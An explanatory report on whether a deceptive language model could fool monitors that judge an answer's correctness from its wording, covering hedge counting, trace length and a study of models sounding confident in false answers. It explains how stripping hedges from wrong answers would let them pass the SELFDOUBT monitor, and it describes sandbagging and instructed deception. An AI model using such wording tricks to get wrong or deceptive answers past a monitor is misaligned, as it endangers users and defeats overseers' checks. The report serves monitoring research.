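# Can a deceptive model fool monitors that judge confidence from its wording?

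## What is a text-based confidence monitor, and what would fooling it mean?

A text-based confidence monitor is a program that reads a language model's answer and estimates, from the text alone, how likely it is to be right. Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a clinic's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take. It generally isn't, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The chatbot might write "I'm not certain, but I think ibuprofen is probably fine" or "Yes, ibuprofen is fine". Both replies give the same wrong advice, but a monitor that looks for expressions of doubt might score the first at 0.4 and the second at 0.9. If the clinic holds every reply that scores under 0.7 for a pharmacist to check, the second reply goes to the patient unchecked.

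Those replies differ only in wording. If the chatbot is mistaken, its wording may still help a monitor, since a model may write more doubtfully when it is likely to be wrong. But a model with a reason to get bad advice past the monitor might choose the second version, if it has enough control over its phrasing. Whether models can do this, and how useful a monitor would still be if they can, are mostly empirical questions.

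### Why judge an answer by its wording

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, argue that many companies use language models at too large a scale to review every response, and that reviewing a random sample is unlikely to be enough where mistakes have serious consequences. They give each response a score between 0 and 1 and flag it when the score falls below a chosen threshold, so that reviewers spend their time on the doubtful cases. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, mention that a system can also respond to a flag by declining to answer, running an outside check or passing the question to a stronger model.

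Reading the text also takes little computing power. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads a question and an answer and returns a probability that the answer is right, in a single pass. They say one well-known alternative, which generates several answers and compares their meanings, takes five to ten times the normal computing budget. The smallest version of their monitor has 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and does almost as well as their largest.

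The other reason is that text is often the only evidence available. Most of the strongest models can be used only through their developers' interfaces, which return little else.

### What an overseer may see

An overseer's access can range from a single finished answer to the model's internal workings. The table runs from least to most.

| What the overseer sees | What this makes measurable | Output-only monitoring? |
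|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Expressions of doubt, a stated percentage, length | Yes |
| Reasoning trace, or a summary of it | Doubt and self-checking along the way | Yes |
| Several sampled answers | Whether the answers agree | Yes |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured the words it wrote | No |
| Activations | Whatever a classifier can extract from internal states | No |

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text it produced. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and an activation probe is a small classifier trained on them. Output-only monitoring is oversight that uses the text a model writes but not its token probabilities or activations, so it covers the first three rows.

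Customers of the big developers mostly have only the access described in those rows, and only part of what the second one describes. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Users can ask for a summary, which a separate model writes, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also hides raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, and Google describes the "thought summaries" of its Gemini models as summarized versions of the raw thoughts. A monitor that looks for doubt in the reasoning may therefore miss it, because a summary can leave out the phrases that express doubt.

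Token probabilities are just as hard to get. In 2025 Microsoft listed them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Developers in a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message to the same effect for later models, though one developer got probabilities from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the corresponding field as always empty. The companies that make the models have direct access to them and face no such limits, so those restricted to monitoring outputs are mainly customers, outside auditors and anyone building a product on someone else's model.

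Sampling several answers is the most an overseer can do with text alone. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that asks a model the same question repeatedly, sometimes after rewording or reordering the accompanying passage. In one example, a model asked which country Normandy is in answers France, Denmark, Iceland or Norway, depending on the version of the passage it reads. Such varied answers are a good sign that the model is unsure, however firmly it phrases each one. The method counts the different meanings among the replies, measures how much their wording overlaps, and feeds both into a simple statistical model that estimates the chance of a correct answer.

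*Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes a borderline case, a monitor for AI agents that uses token probabilities from a second model, which scores the action the agent has proposed. This still counts as output-only monitoring because the monitor can't see the agent's own probabilities. The literature's usual term, "black-box", is less helpful here because its definition varies. Bouchard and Chauhan use it only for comparing several answers, while Wang and Zhang use it for anything visible from outside, including stated percentages.

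### Cues, scores and false alarms

A surface cue is a feature of wording or style that can change while the answer stays the same. Examples include length, hedges (words or phrases that express doubt, such as "perhaps" or "I am not sure"), and stated confidence (the probability or degree of certainty that a model writes down for its answer). Disagreement among sampled answers is not a surface cue, because it cannot change unless the answers do.

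Monitors turn these cues into scores in different ways. A stated percentage converts directly, so "Confidence: 78%" becomes 0.78. Hedges have to be translated into numbers, and Wang and Zhang describe several ways to do this. People can assign a number to each phrase, so that "I am not very sure" might count as 0.3. A program can learn the numbers from a small set of answers already marked right or wrong, or a second language model can read the phrase in context and pick a number. A trained monitor like Pinocchio doesn't use a list of phrases. It learns from thousands of marked answers which patterns in the text correlate with being right.

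Such a score should meet two separate requirements. The first is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. About 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct, and the same test applies to a monitor's scores. But calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If a model gets 70% of questions right, a monitor that scores every answer at 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check.

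That requires ranking, which is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case (here, a right answer) scores higher than a random negative one (a wrong answer). A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. They form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Now suppose the wrong answer at 0.7 is reworded to sound certain and scores 0.95, higher than all three right answers. Only three of the six pairs are still ranked correctly, so in this tiny example, rewording one answer lowers the AUROC to 0.5, the level of guessing.

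In real data too, calibration can improve without any improvement in ranking. Hayes and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.30 between models' stated confidence and their results. Refitting the scale on answers with known outcomes cut the gap to 0.03, but the AUROC stayed at 0.61 because rescaling the numbers doesn't change their order.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. The harmless cases are right answers for a monitor of correctness and honest answers for a detector of deception. In the example before the rewording, a threshold of 0.75 catches both wrong answers but also flags one right answer in three. After the rewording, catching the wrong answer at 0.95 requires a threshold above 0.95, which also flags every right answer. Even at a false alarm rate of 5%, a service that gives 90,000 right answers a day would send 4,500 of them to reviewers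 unnecessarily. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it can look respectable even when no threshold with a tolerable false alarm rate catches many wrong or deceptive answers.

### Deception, error and habit

In this report, a deceptive model is one that writes something misleading to further a goal, while a mistaken model is simply wrong. Either could write "Yes, ibuprofen is fine," so researchers need evidence beyond the text to tell them apart, such as the same model giving the right answer when it has no incentive to mislead.

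A model can also mislead readers through a habit of wording, a common case that is neither a plain factual error nor deception. Wang and Zhang warn that expressed confidence may reflect a communication style the model learned in training rather than how much it knows. A model that sounds sure about everything misleads its readers without any goal of doing so. This problem is more tractable than deception because a fixed habit leaves a stable relationship between wording and accuracy. Refitting the scale on marked answers can correct for it, as it did for Hayes and colleagues. A deceptive model could sound different on exactly the answers that matter, and a correction worked out on ordinary answers would not apply to those.

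### Three ways to mislead

The ibuprofen reply sounds surer than is warranted, so the wrong answer gets a high score and nobody checks it. This is the failure most people have in mind, and confidence monitors exist to prevent it.

A model could also sound less sure, or less able, than it is. A developer might restrict a model that does too well on a test of dangerous skills, which would give the model a reason to do badly. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. In everyday use, needless hedging on right answers would do damage more slowly. It would raise the false alarm rate, waste reviewers' time, and tempt whoever runs the system to lower the threshold, which would let more wrong answers through.

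The remaining option is to express whatever level of confidence looks normal. A model that is right 80% of the time could write "about 80% sure" under every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help a monitor identify which 20% of the answers are wrong. This seems to me the hardest of the three to catch from wording, since neither a check for excess confidence nor a check for excess doubt would flag any of the answers.

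### What a model would need

To deliberately mislead a monitor in any of these ways, a model would need control over the cue, a reason to use it, and some idea of what the monitor reads.

Control means being able to change the wording selectively while keeping the answer. The model must be able to write misleading answers in one tone and the rest in another, or to keep its tone level when its underlying certainty varies. A model that can only sound certain lacks this control.

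A model's reason to deceive might come from an operator's instructions, such as a request for a sales pitch, or from a goal it picked up in training that honest answers would get in the way of. Even without a deceptive goal, training that rewards answers that sound sure will push models towards sounding sure, and a monitor that relies on hedges will do worse.

How much a model must know about a monitor to fool it depends on the monitor. Some designs are easy to guess. The monitor in *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) is built around counting hedges and signs of checking in the reasoning trace, which are cues that anyone might think of first. Pinocchio is harder to guess. When Hayes and colleagues deleted the hedges from every response, its AUROC rose by 0.0015, and when they inserted hedges everywhere, it fell by 0.0185. They conclude that the monitor responds to something that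 surface hedges do not control.

That is decent evidence that Pinocchio can rank ordinary answers without hedges. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the edits applied to right and wrong answers alike. If inserting "maybe" everywhere lowered every score by the same amount, the order of the scores would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. A deceptive model would have no reason to treat right and wrong answers the same way. A more telling experiment would remove hedges only from the wrong answers and count how many more of them pass the threshold.

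## How well does wording predict correct answers when the model has nothing to hide?

On ordinary test questions, wording predicts correctness moderately well. Some of the best evidence comes from SELFDOUBT, the monitor that counts hedges and signs of checking in a reasoning trace. Pandey and colleagues found that traces with no hedges led to the right answer 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. This is only a correlation, and it would no longer hold if wrong answers stopped containing hedges.

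### How SELFDOUBT scores a trace

A fixed list of hedges would miss phrases that a particular model uses often, so Pandey and colleagues built their lists in two stages. First, they asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that an unsure speaker uses and 50 that a speaker uses while testing an answer. They kept words that came up in at least three of the five runs for at least three of the four models. Then they used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings, to drop words that didn't fit and pick the ten most typical of each kind. The hedges include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checking words include "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".

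The second stage adapts the lists to one model, using 90 of its reasoning traces. Nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. A program collects every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine traces, and measures how close its meaning is to the hedges and to the checking words. It adds each phrase that is clearly closer to one group to that group's list, and discards the rest. Pandey and colleagues set the cut-offs separately for each model after looking at the data, so the method still involves some human judgement.

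To score a new trace, the monitor counts the hedges (h) and the checking phrases (v) and calculates the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. A trace with three hedges and no checking phrases scores 3. With five checking phrases, the same three hedges score 0.5, on the theory that checking resolves doubt. The monitor only matches phrases, so "let me verify" counts whether or not the model then verifies anything.

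SELFDOUBT accepts an answer outright if its trace contains no hedges. For all other answers, it combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence, which the model is prompted to give as a percentage. To put the two on the same scale, it calculates how many standard deviations each lies above or below its average in the 90 traces. It then subtracts the ratio's score from the confidence score, because a high ratio suggests that the answer is wrong. By default, it accepts the answer if the result is zero or more.

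Suppose the ratio averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and stated confidence averages 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trace with three hedges, five checking phrases and a stated confidence of 80% gets +1 for its ratio and −0.5 for its confidence, for a total of +0.5, so the monitor accepts the answer. Without the checking phrases, the total would be about −1.2 and the monitor would send the answer to a reviewer.

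### What it achieved on 5,455 answers

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three benchmarks of mostly multiple-choice questions, covering graduate-level science, academic subjects and reasoning puzzles. Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedges, and 1,330 of those (96.1%) led to the right answer. With the second step included, the monitor accepted about 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right.

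One person re-examined the 54 hedge-free answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong and judged that only eight were real mistakes. The others came from faulty answer keys, formatting mismatches or ambiguous questions. Counting only those eight as errors would raise the accuracy of hedge-free traces to 99.4%. But the audit left out the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may be wrong, so I would rely on the original 96.1%. The models' stated confidence in the eight real mistakes averaged 98%, so checking stated confidence as well would not have caught them.

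The table compares average AUROCs across the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Semantic entropy, the main alternative, samples several answers (ten here) and measures how much their meanings vary.

| Score | Full traces | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
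| Stated confidence alone | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Trace length alone | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

SELFDOUBT's lead over semantic entropy is statistically significant, and it takes about a tenth as much compute to run. Its lead over the combination of trace length and stated confidence is not significant, so those two measures provide most of the benefit without counting hedges.

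Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions explain only a small part of the gap between an AUROC of 0.79 and a perfect 1.0. No score based on a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which limits how high AUROC can go. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) derives a formula for this limit. For a model that gets 80% of four-option questions right, the limit is about 0.96.

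### Dependence on the reasoning text

SELFDOUBT needs reasoning text as well as a final answer. Four of the seven models, from the Qwen3 and GPT OSS families, provided full reasoning traces. The other three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) provided only summaries. If a model returned no reasoning text, the monitor would have nothing to count and could use only the stated confidence.

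Summaries predicted correct answers well for two of the three models. Just over half of Claude's summaries had no hedges, and 98.1% of those came with correct answers. About half of Grok's summaries also had no hedges, and 94.8% of those came with correct answers.

The rule failed on Gemini, where only seven of 775 summaries contained no hedges and only four of those seven answers were right. On the reasoning puzzles, SELFDOUBT's AUROC for Gemini was 0.64, while trace length alone reached 0.83. Pandey and colleagues blame the summaries, which were so compressed that they left too few usable phrases. Their cut-off for Gemini's hedge list was also looser than for any other model, which may have let in phrases that don't express doubt. In deployment, they switch off the automatic acceptance rule for any model with fewer than four hedge-free traces among its 90. In their test, this excluded only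 Gemini.

The choice of phrases matters for the other models too. When Pandey and colleagues used only the short starting lists on Claude's summaries for one benchmark, the AUROC of the ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.70. "Hedge-free" therefore means only free of the hedges on the list, and if a model expresses doubt in other words, the monitor will treat it as certain.

### Trace length

Length is an even simpler cue, since a model tends to write more when it struggles with a question. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten datasets and found that length predicted correctness about as well as stated confidence did. Adding the two together predicted it better than either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons on the larger models. Length still had some predictive value among questions of similar difficulty,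 so the effect isn't only due to harder questions needing longer reasoning.

Length is less reliable for judging a single answer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups' lengths overlapped substantially. Althoubi found that length separated right from wrong answers better on open-ended mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97, than on multiple choice, where they were 0.52 to 0.80. Length's AUROC also fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on new benchmarks, one of the largest drops among the signals.

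On very hard questions, the length of a model's reasoning may not help an overseer predict whether its answer is correct. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) compared a mathematics benchmark on which two models got about 70% right with a much harder one on which they got about 9%. Accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points for every extra thousand words of reasoning on the easier benchmark, but they found no such pattern on the harder one. Words such as "guess" and "stuck" were associated with wrong answers on both. The researchers found no word that was reliably associated with right answers, so the useful signal was in expressions of doubt. But the share of sentences containing a hedge was only weakly related to accuracy, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.24.

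### Do hedges add anything to length?

A longer trace has more room for hedges, so a hedge count might be only a rough measure of length. Althoubi tested this on a small Qwen model answering mathematics questions. Hedge counts predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but after a statistical correction for length this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Althoubi concludes that such counts are really measuring length.

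That result comes from one model on one benchmark, and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives some evidence against generalising it. After adjusting for length, hedges were still denser in wrong attempts on one of two problem sets. On the other, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

SELFDOUBT's ratio is less exposed to this problem than a plain count because longer traces also contain more checking phrases. On the same questions, the ratio had a higher average AUROC than length (0.75 against 0.70), which suggests that it measures something besides length. The rule for hedge-free traces doesn't adjust for length in this way, so it probably favours short traces, which have fewer chances to contain a hedge. Many of those will be answers to easy questions.

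### Hard questions or wrong answers?

Hedges could predict errors because they mark hard questions, or because they mark the particular attempts that go wrong. To separate these explanations, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared hedged and unhedged attempts at the same question, using eight attempts at each of 250 mathematics problems by the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a small Qwen model. For the reasoning version, attempts that expressed doubt were about as accurate as the others (+0.6 percentage points). For the non-reasoning version, they were 9.4 points less accurate.

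Self-correction was more informative. When the reasoning version revised an earlier step, it was 27 points more accurate than in its other attempts at the same question. This somewhat supports SELFDOUBT's practice of counting checking phrases as well as hedges, although revising a step is not quite the same as checking an answer.

If this holds for other reasoning models, hedges mostly indicate which questions are hard. An overseer can use them to decide which answers reviewers should check, but they don't help much in catching wrong answers to easy questions.

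How much a model hedges also depends on how its developers trained it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. For one of the models, a rating of how sure the text sounded on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training. A measure of its internal confidence, based on token probabilities and activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. This mismatch arose without any deception, and a monitor's settings for the original model would not suit the retrained version.

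### Can an outside reader recover stated confidence?

SELFDOUBT treats stated confidence as a second source of evidence alongside the wording of the trace, but the two may overlap a great deal. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) put 270 questions to a version of DeepSeek R1 and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. With no reasoning, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.56). The AUROC rose to 0.80 when the model reasoned for a few hundred tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word).

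They then gave the reasoning trace, without the final answer or stated confidence, to a different model. This reader listed the answers considered in the trace and estimated how likely each was to be DeepSeek's final choice. Estimates spread over several answers counted as uncertainty. With the longest traces, the reader's scores had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

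So an outside reader can recover most of the information about correctness in DeepSeek's stated confidence, but not the exact percentages. The correlation between the reader's scores and DeepSeek's was only 0.57. The prompt also told DeepSeek to discuss its confidence while reasoning, which must have made the reader's task easier. One sample trace includes the sentence "My confidence is high".

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives to estimate it. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because a model could have an internal sense of confidence and also reveal it in its reasoning. More importantly for monitoring, the reasoning trace and the stated percentage are not independent checks, so a model that could shape its reasoning text could probably shift both.

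### What happens if wrong answers lose their hedges

In a hypothetical example with starting numbers close to SELFDOUBT's results, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. The monitor accepts the 250 answers whose traces contain no hedges, and 240 of those (96%) are right. The traces for the other 190 wrong answers all contain hedges, so the monitor holds those answers back.

If some of those 190 wrong answers were stated without hedges and nothing else changed, the model would be just as accurate, but the monitor would accept more of its mistakes.

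| Wrong answers that lose their hedges | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 96% |
| 50 | 300 | 80% |
| 95 | 345 | 70% |
| 190 | 440 | 55% |

In the last row, the monitor accepts every wrong answer, and all 560 answers it holds back are correct. The answers it accepts are therefore less accurate than a random selection, 80% of which would be correct.

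The 96% depends on how often right and wrong answers are hedge-free. At the start, 30% of right answers are (240 of 800), compared with 5% of wrong ones (10 of 200). If w is the share of wrong answers that are hedge-free, the share of accepted answers that are right is 240 / (240 + 200w). The rule stops being useful when w reaches 30%, because right and wrong answers are then equally likely to pass. That happens if only 50 of the 190 hedged wrong answers, or about a quarter, lose their hedges. Pandey and colleagues measured how often wrong answers were hedge-free in seven models under test conditions, but the rate could differ in other models or circumstances.

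The example assumes that wrong answers contain hedges, but a deceptive model might have none to remove. Hedges are informative because a struggling model tends to write them, and a model that knows ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin doesn't have to struggle to write the opposite. Its reasoning might still reveal the deception, for example by stating the plan openly, but a monitor that only counts hedges and phrases about checking would not detect it.

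It is unknown whether a real model could defeat SELFDOUBT this way. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a model or prompt could distort the score by suppressing hedges or adding checking phrases without actually checking, and they say they have not tested this. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, presents SELFDOUBT as a "failure diagnostic" and mentions no test against a model with a reason to mislead. As of December 2026, no later study appears to have run such a test. The monitor's calibration would not reveal the problem, because nobody checks whether the 90 answers it uses are correct.

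## Can a model sound surer of an answer than it reports being?

A model can defend an answer firmly while reporting that the answer is probably false. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, found this pattern in deceptive answers from several models. They also made the models more assertive without changing how likely the models rated their answers to be true. An overseer who asks a model directly whether its answer is true may therefore catch deception that a confident tone would hide. But the model could also lie in reply to that question, and these experiments gave it no reason to.

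### Two questions about the same answer

Asad and colleagues had each model answer a question and then rate its answer in two ways. Reported belief (b) is the model's written estimate of how likely the answer is to be true. Commitment (c) is its estimate of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, based on how coherent and persuasive the reasoning is, not on whether the answer is true.

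For each rating, the model picked one of ten phrases. The belief scale runs from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct", and the commitment scale from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense". The researchers converted the phrases to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the difference:

gap = c − b

In one scenario, the model Qwen3-32B played a salesperson who had to convince customers that a counterfeit luxury item was authentic. Qwen suggested describing the item's luxurious qualities without naming a brand. It rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05, a gap of 0.70.

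The prompt partly encourages such gaps by stating that an answer can be highly defensible yet unlikely to be true, so how the gap varies is more informative than its existence. Neither rating establishes what the model believes or whether it would keep defending its answer in an argument.

Commitment is also only a rough guide to how sure an answer sounds. When student volunteers rated how confident 231 responses sounded, their ratings correlated at just 0.32 with the models' commitment. They rated deceptive responses almost as confident as the others (7.4 against 7.9 out of 10), so they would have had difficulty picking out the deceptive ones by tone alone.

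### Five prompts and three benchmarks

Each model worked under five different prompts, all followed by the same two rating questions.

| Prompt | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Whatever the model's reasoning leads to | None specified |
| Persuasive | The answer it believes is correct | Confident and persuasive |
| Plain Falsehood | A factually incorrect answer | Plain, with no added emphasis |
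| Credible Falsehood | A factually incorrect answer | Honest-seeming |
| Inflated Falsehood | A factually incorrect answer | Honest-seeming, with maximum certainty and no hedging |

The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each. DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios that pressured the model to mislead someone, including the one about the counterfeit. MASK supplied 334 items on known facts and disinformation, such as a request for a blog post arguing that birds are surveillance devices. The main models were Qwen, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, which are all fairly small and which anyone can download.

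A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, labeled each answer as deceptive or not. It read the question, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but not the two ratings. Student annotators agreed with 94% of its "deceptive" labels, and it flagged 89% of the answers they considered deceptive. Three other models judged a sample of 600 responses and agreed with GPT-5-Nano on 70% to 82% of them.

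On ThoughtCrime, GPT-5-Nano flagged at most 1% of the answers to the Neutral and Persuasive prompts as deceptive, compared with 64% to 100% of the answers to the three falsehood prompts. Deception occurred on the other two benchmarks even under the Neutral prompt, at rates of 11% to 57% on DeceptionBench and 8% to 27% on MASK. Asad and colleagues call this emergent deception because their prompt didn't request a falsehood. That label is too broad, since the scenario itself may include such a request, as the counterfeit scenario does.

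### What changed when models had to sound certain

Asking for a false answer lowered the belief rating more than the commitment rating. Between the Neutral and Plain Falsehood prompts, Qwen's average belief on ThoughtCrime fell by 0.81 and its commitment by 0.54.

The prompt that demanded maximum certainty then raised commitment and left belief where it was. The table gives averages for deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime.

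| Model | Commitment: Credible → Inflated | Belief: Credible → Inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.46 → 0.66 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| GLM | 0.44 → 0.65 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

Qwen's commitment to its ordinary answers under the Neutral prompt averaged 0.84, so its commitment to deceptive answers had risen to about the same level. A monitor that used commitment alone could barely have told the two groups apart. Belief still separated them clearly, at 0.90 for the ordinary answers and 0.05 for the deceptive ones.

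Part of this rise is compliance. The Inflated Falsehood prompt instructed the model to report the highest confidence category it could justify, and the answer form labelled the commitment rating "Confidence". The form labelled the belief rating "Truth Confidence", so the models could have raised that too, but they didn't. This is mild evidence that a general instruction to sound certain does not always raise belief reports. However, the same prompt asked for an incorrect answer, so a low belief rating also confirmed that the model had followed that instruction.

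An instruction to seem honest, with no mention of certainty, had a smaller effect in the same direction. Compared with Plain Falsehood, this Credible Falsehood prompt raised commitment in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 0.26, while average belief changed by no more than 0.03.

When the prompt didn't request a falsehood, Qwen and GLM still reported more commitment than belief in their deceptive answers, and less commitment than belief in the rest. But their deceptive answers were not especially assertive. Under the Neutral prompt on DeceptionBench, Qwen's commitment averaged 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.74 for the others, while its belief averaged 0.35 and 0.81. The lower commitment in deceptive answers would help a monitor of tone somewhat, but it might not if someone told the model to sound certain.

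DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, showed the same reversal, strongly on MASK but only marginally on DeceptionBench. GPT-OSS mostly didn't show it. It rarely deceived without being told to, and when it did on DeceptionBench, its average belief was 0.78, no lower than in its other answers. That average comes from only 27 deceptive answers, too few to say much about the model.

### Training and readers

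Training can also raise commitment without any instruction about tone. Asad and colleagues trained a version of Qwen on nearly 22,000 ThoughtCrime examples, each pairing a scenario with its unethical option. The examples contained no confidence ratings or instructions to deceive. On DeceptionBench and MASK, which were not used in training, average commitment under the Neutral prompt rose by about 0.10, while average belief changed by 0.002 or less.

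The shift was larger among the most assertive answers. On the DeceptionBench questions where both versions deceived, the share of answers with a commitment of 0.85 or more rose from 5% to 40%, and on MASK from 8% to 37%. The extra commitment was a side effect of training on unethical choices, and ordinary training that rewards a confident tone might widen the gap too. When the researchers showed the trained model its own deceptive responses, it still labelled at least 95% of them deceptive.

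Readers tended to find answers with higher commitment more persuasive. They compared pairs of deceptive responses to the same question and said which was more likely to influence their own thinking. Excluding ties, they picked the response with higher commitment in 37 of 47 choices, or about 79%. With so few choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 89%.

This doesn't show that commitment caused the preference. One response in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from the retrained version, so they could also differ in content and style. In one pair, readers preferred the more assertive response partly because it gave a clearer justification.

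### Asking again without the original prompt

A model might rate its answer as unlikely to be correct just because it was instructed to write something false. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its own answer in a new conversation and asked again how likely the answer was to be correct. The new conversation included the original question but not the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier ratings.

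On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS still reported an average belief of about 0.05 in their deceptive answers. On the other two benchmarks, belief in the false answers those benchmarks requested mostly rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. For emergent deception under the Neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM rated their deceptive answers at 0.16 to 0.56 on average and their other answers at 0.77 to 0.81. The low ratings therefore did not come only from instructions to give false answers.

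The original prompt did matter for other answers. Under the falsehood prompts, Qwen wrote some answers that GPT-5-Nano did not consider deceptive, including refusals. Qwen's average reported belief in these was between 0.06 and 0.57 in the original conversation, depending on the benchmark and prompt, and between 0.47 and 0.94 in the new one. The role Qwen was playing had lowered its reported belief, which is one sign that these reports can change with the prompt.

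Rating the answer in a new conversation could protect a monitor against a deceptive instruction, because the copy of the model that does the rating never receives the instruction. It would offer less protection against a model that acquired a deceptive goal in training, since every copy would have the same goal.

### How well low belief detects deception

Asad and colleagues used low reported belief as a warning sign of deception and measured how well it ranked deceptive answers above the others. The AUROCs below cover only the Neutral and Persuasive prompts.

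| Model and benchmark | Low belief | Low commitment | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Belief alone works better than the gap between commitment and belief because deceptive answers tend to have lower commitment too. In Qwen's DeceptionBench answers under the Neutral prompt, belief was 0.46 lower for deceptive answers than for the others, but commitment was also 0.18 lower, so the gap differed by only 0.28.

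The ratings from the new conversations give a better idea of what an overseer could catch in practice. Suppose a monitor flags every answer that the model rates "almost certainly incorrect" in a new conversation. Under the Neutral prompt on MASK, this rule would have caught 69% of Qwen's deceptive answers and flagged 6% of its other answers. On DeceptionBench, it would have caught only 34% and flagged 8% of the others. GLM's results were similar, with 60% caught and 8% wrongly flagged on MASK, and 26% and 4% on DeceptionBench.

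MASK is the better test because its items concern facts, whereas it is unclear what it means for a sales strategy or a choice in an ethical dilemma to be "factually correct". Qwen's description of its counterfeit pitch as "almost certainly incorrect" may reflect a judgement that the pitch was dishonest rather than doubt about a factual claim. A monitor of deception could still use that judgement.

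GPT-5-Nano's labelling probably makes the results look better than they should, too. Its instructions required evidence that the model was trying to mislead before it labelled an answer deceptive, and much of that evidence came from the reasoning trace. In the bird example, GPT-OSS wrote in its reasoning that the story was obviously false before presenting it as fact. A model that is so open in its reasoning has little reason to hide its belief when asked. If a model had deceived without leaving such evidence, GPT-5-Nano would probably have labelled its answer non-deceptive.

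### Why 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks

The highest AUROC for reported belief, 0.99, comes from GPT-OSS on ThoughtCrime, with the answers to all five prompts pooled. Almost none of the answers to the Neutral and Persuasive prompts were deceptive, while almost all of GPT-OSS's answers to the falsehood prompts were. A score that only distinguished the falsehood prompts from the others could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.99.

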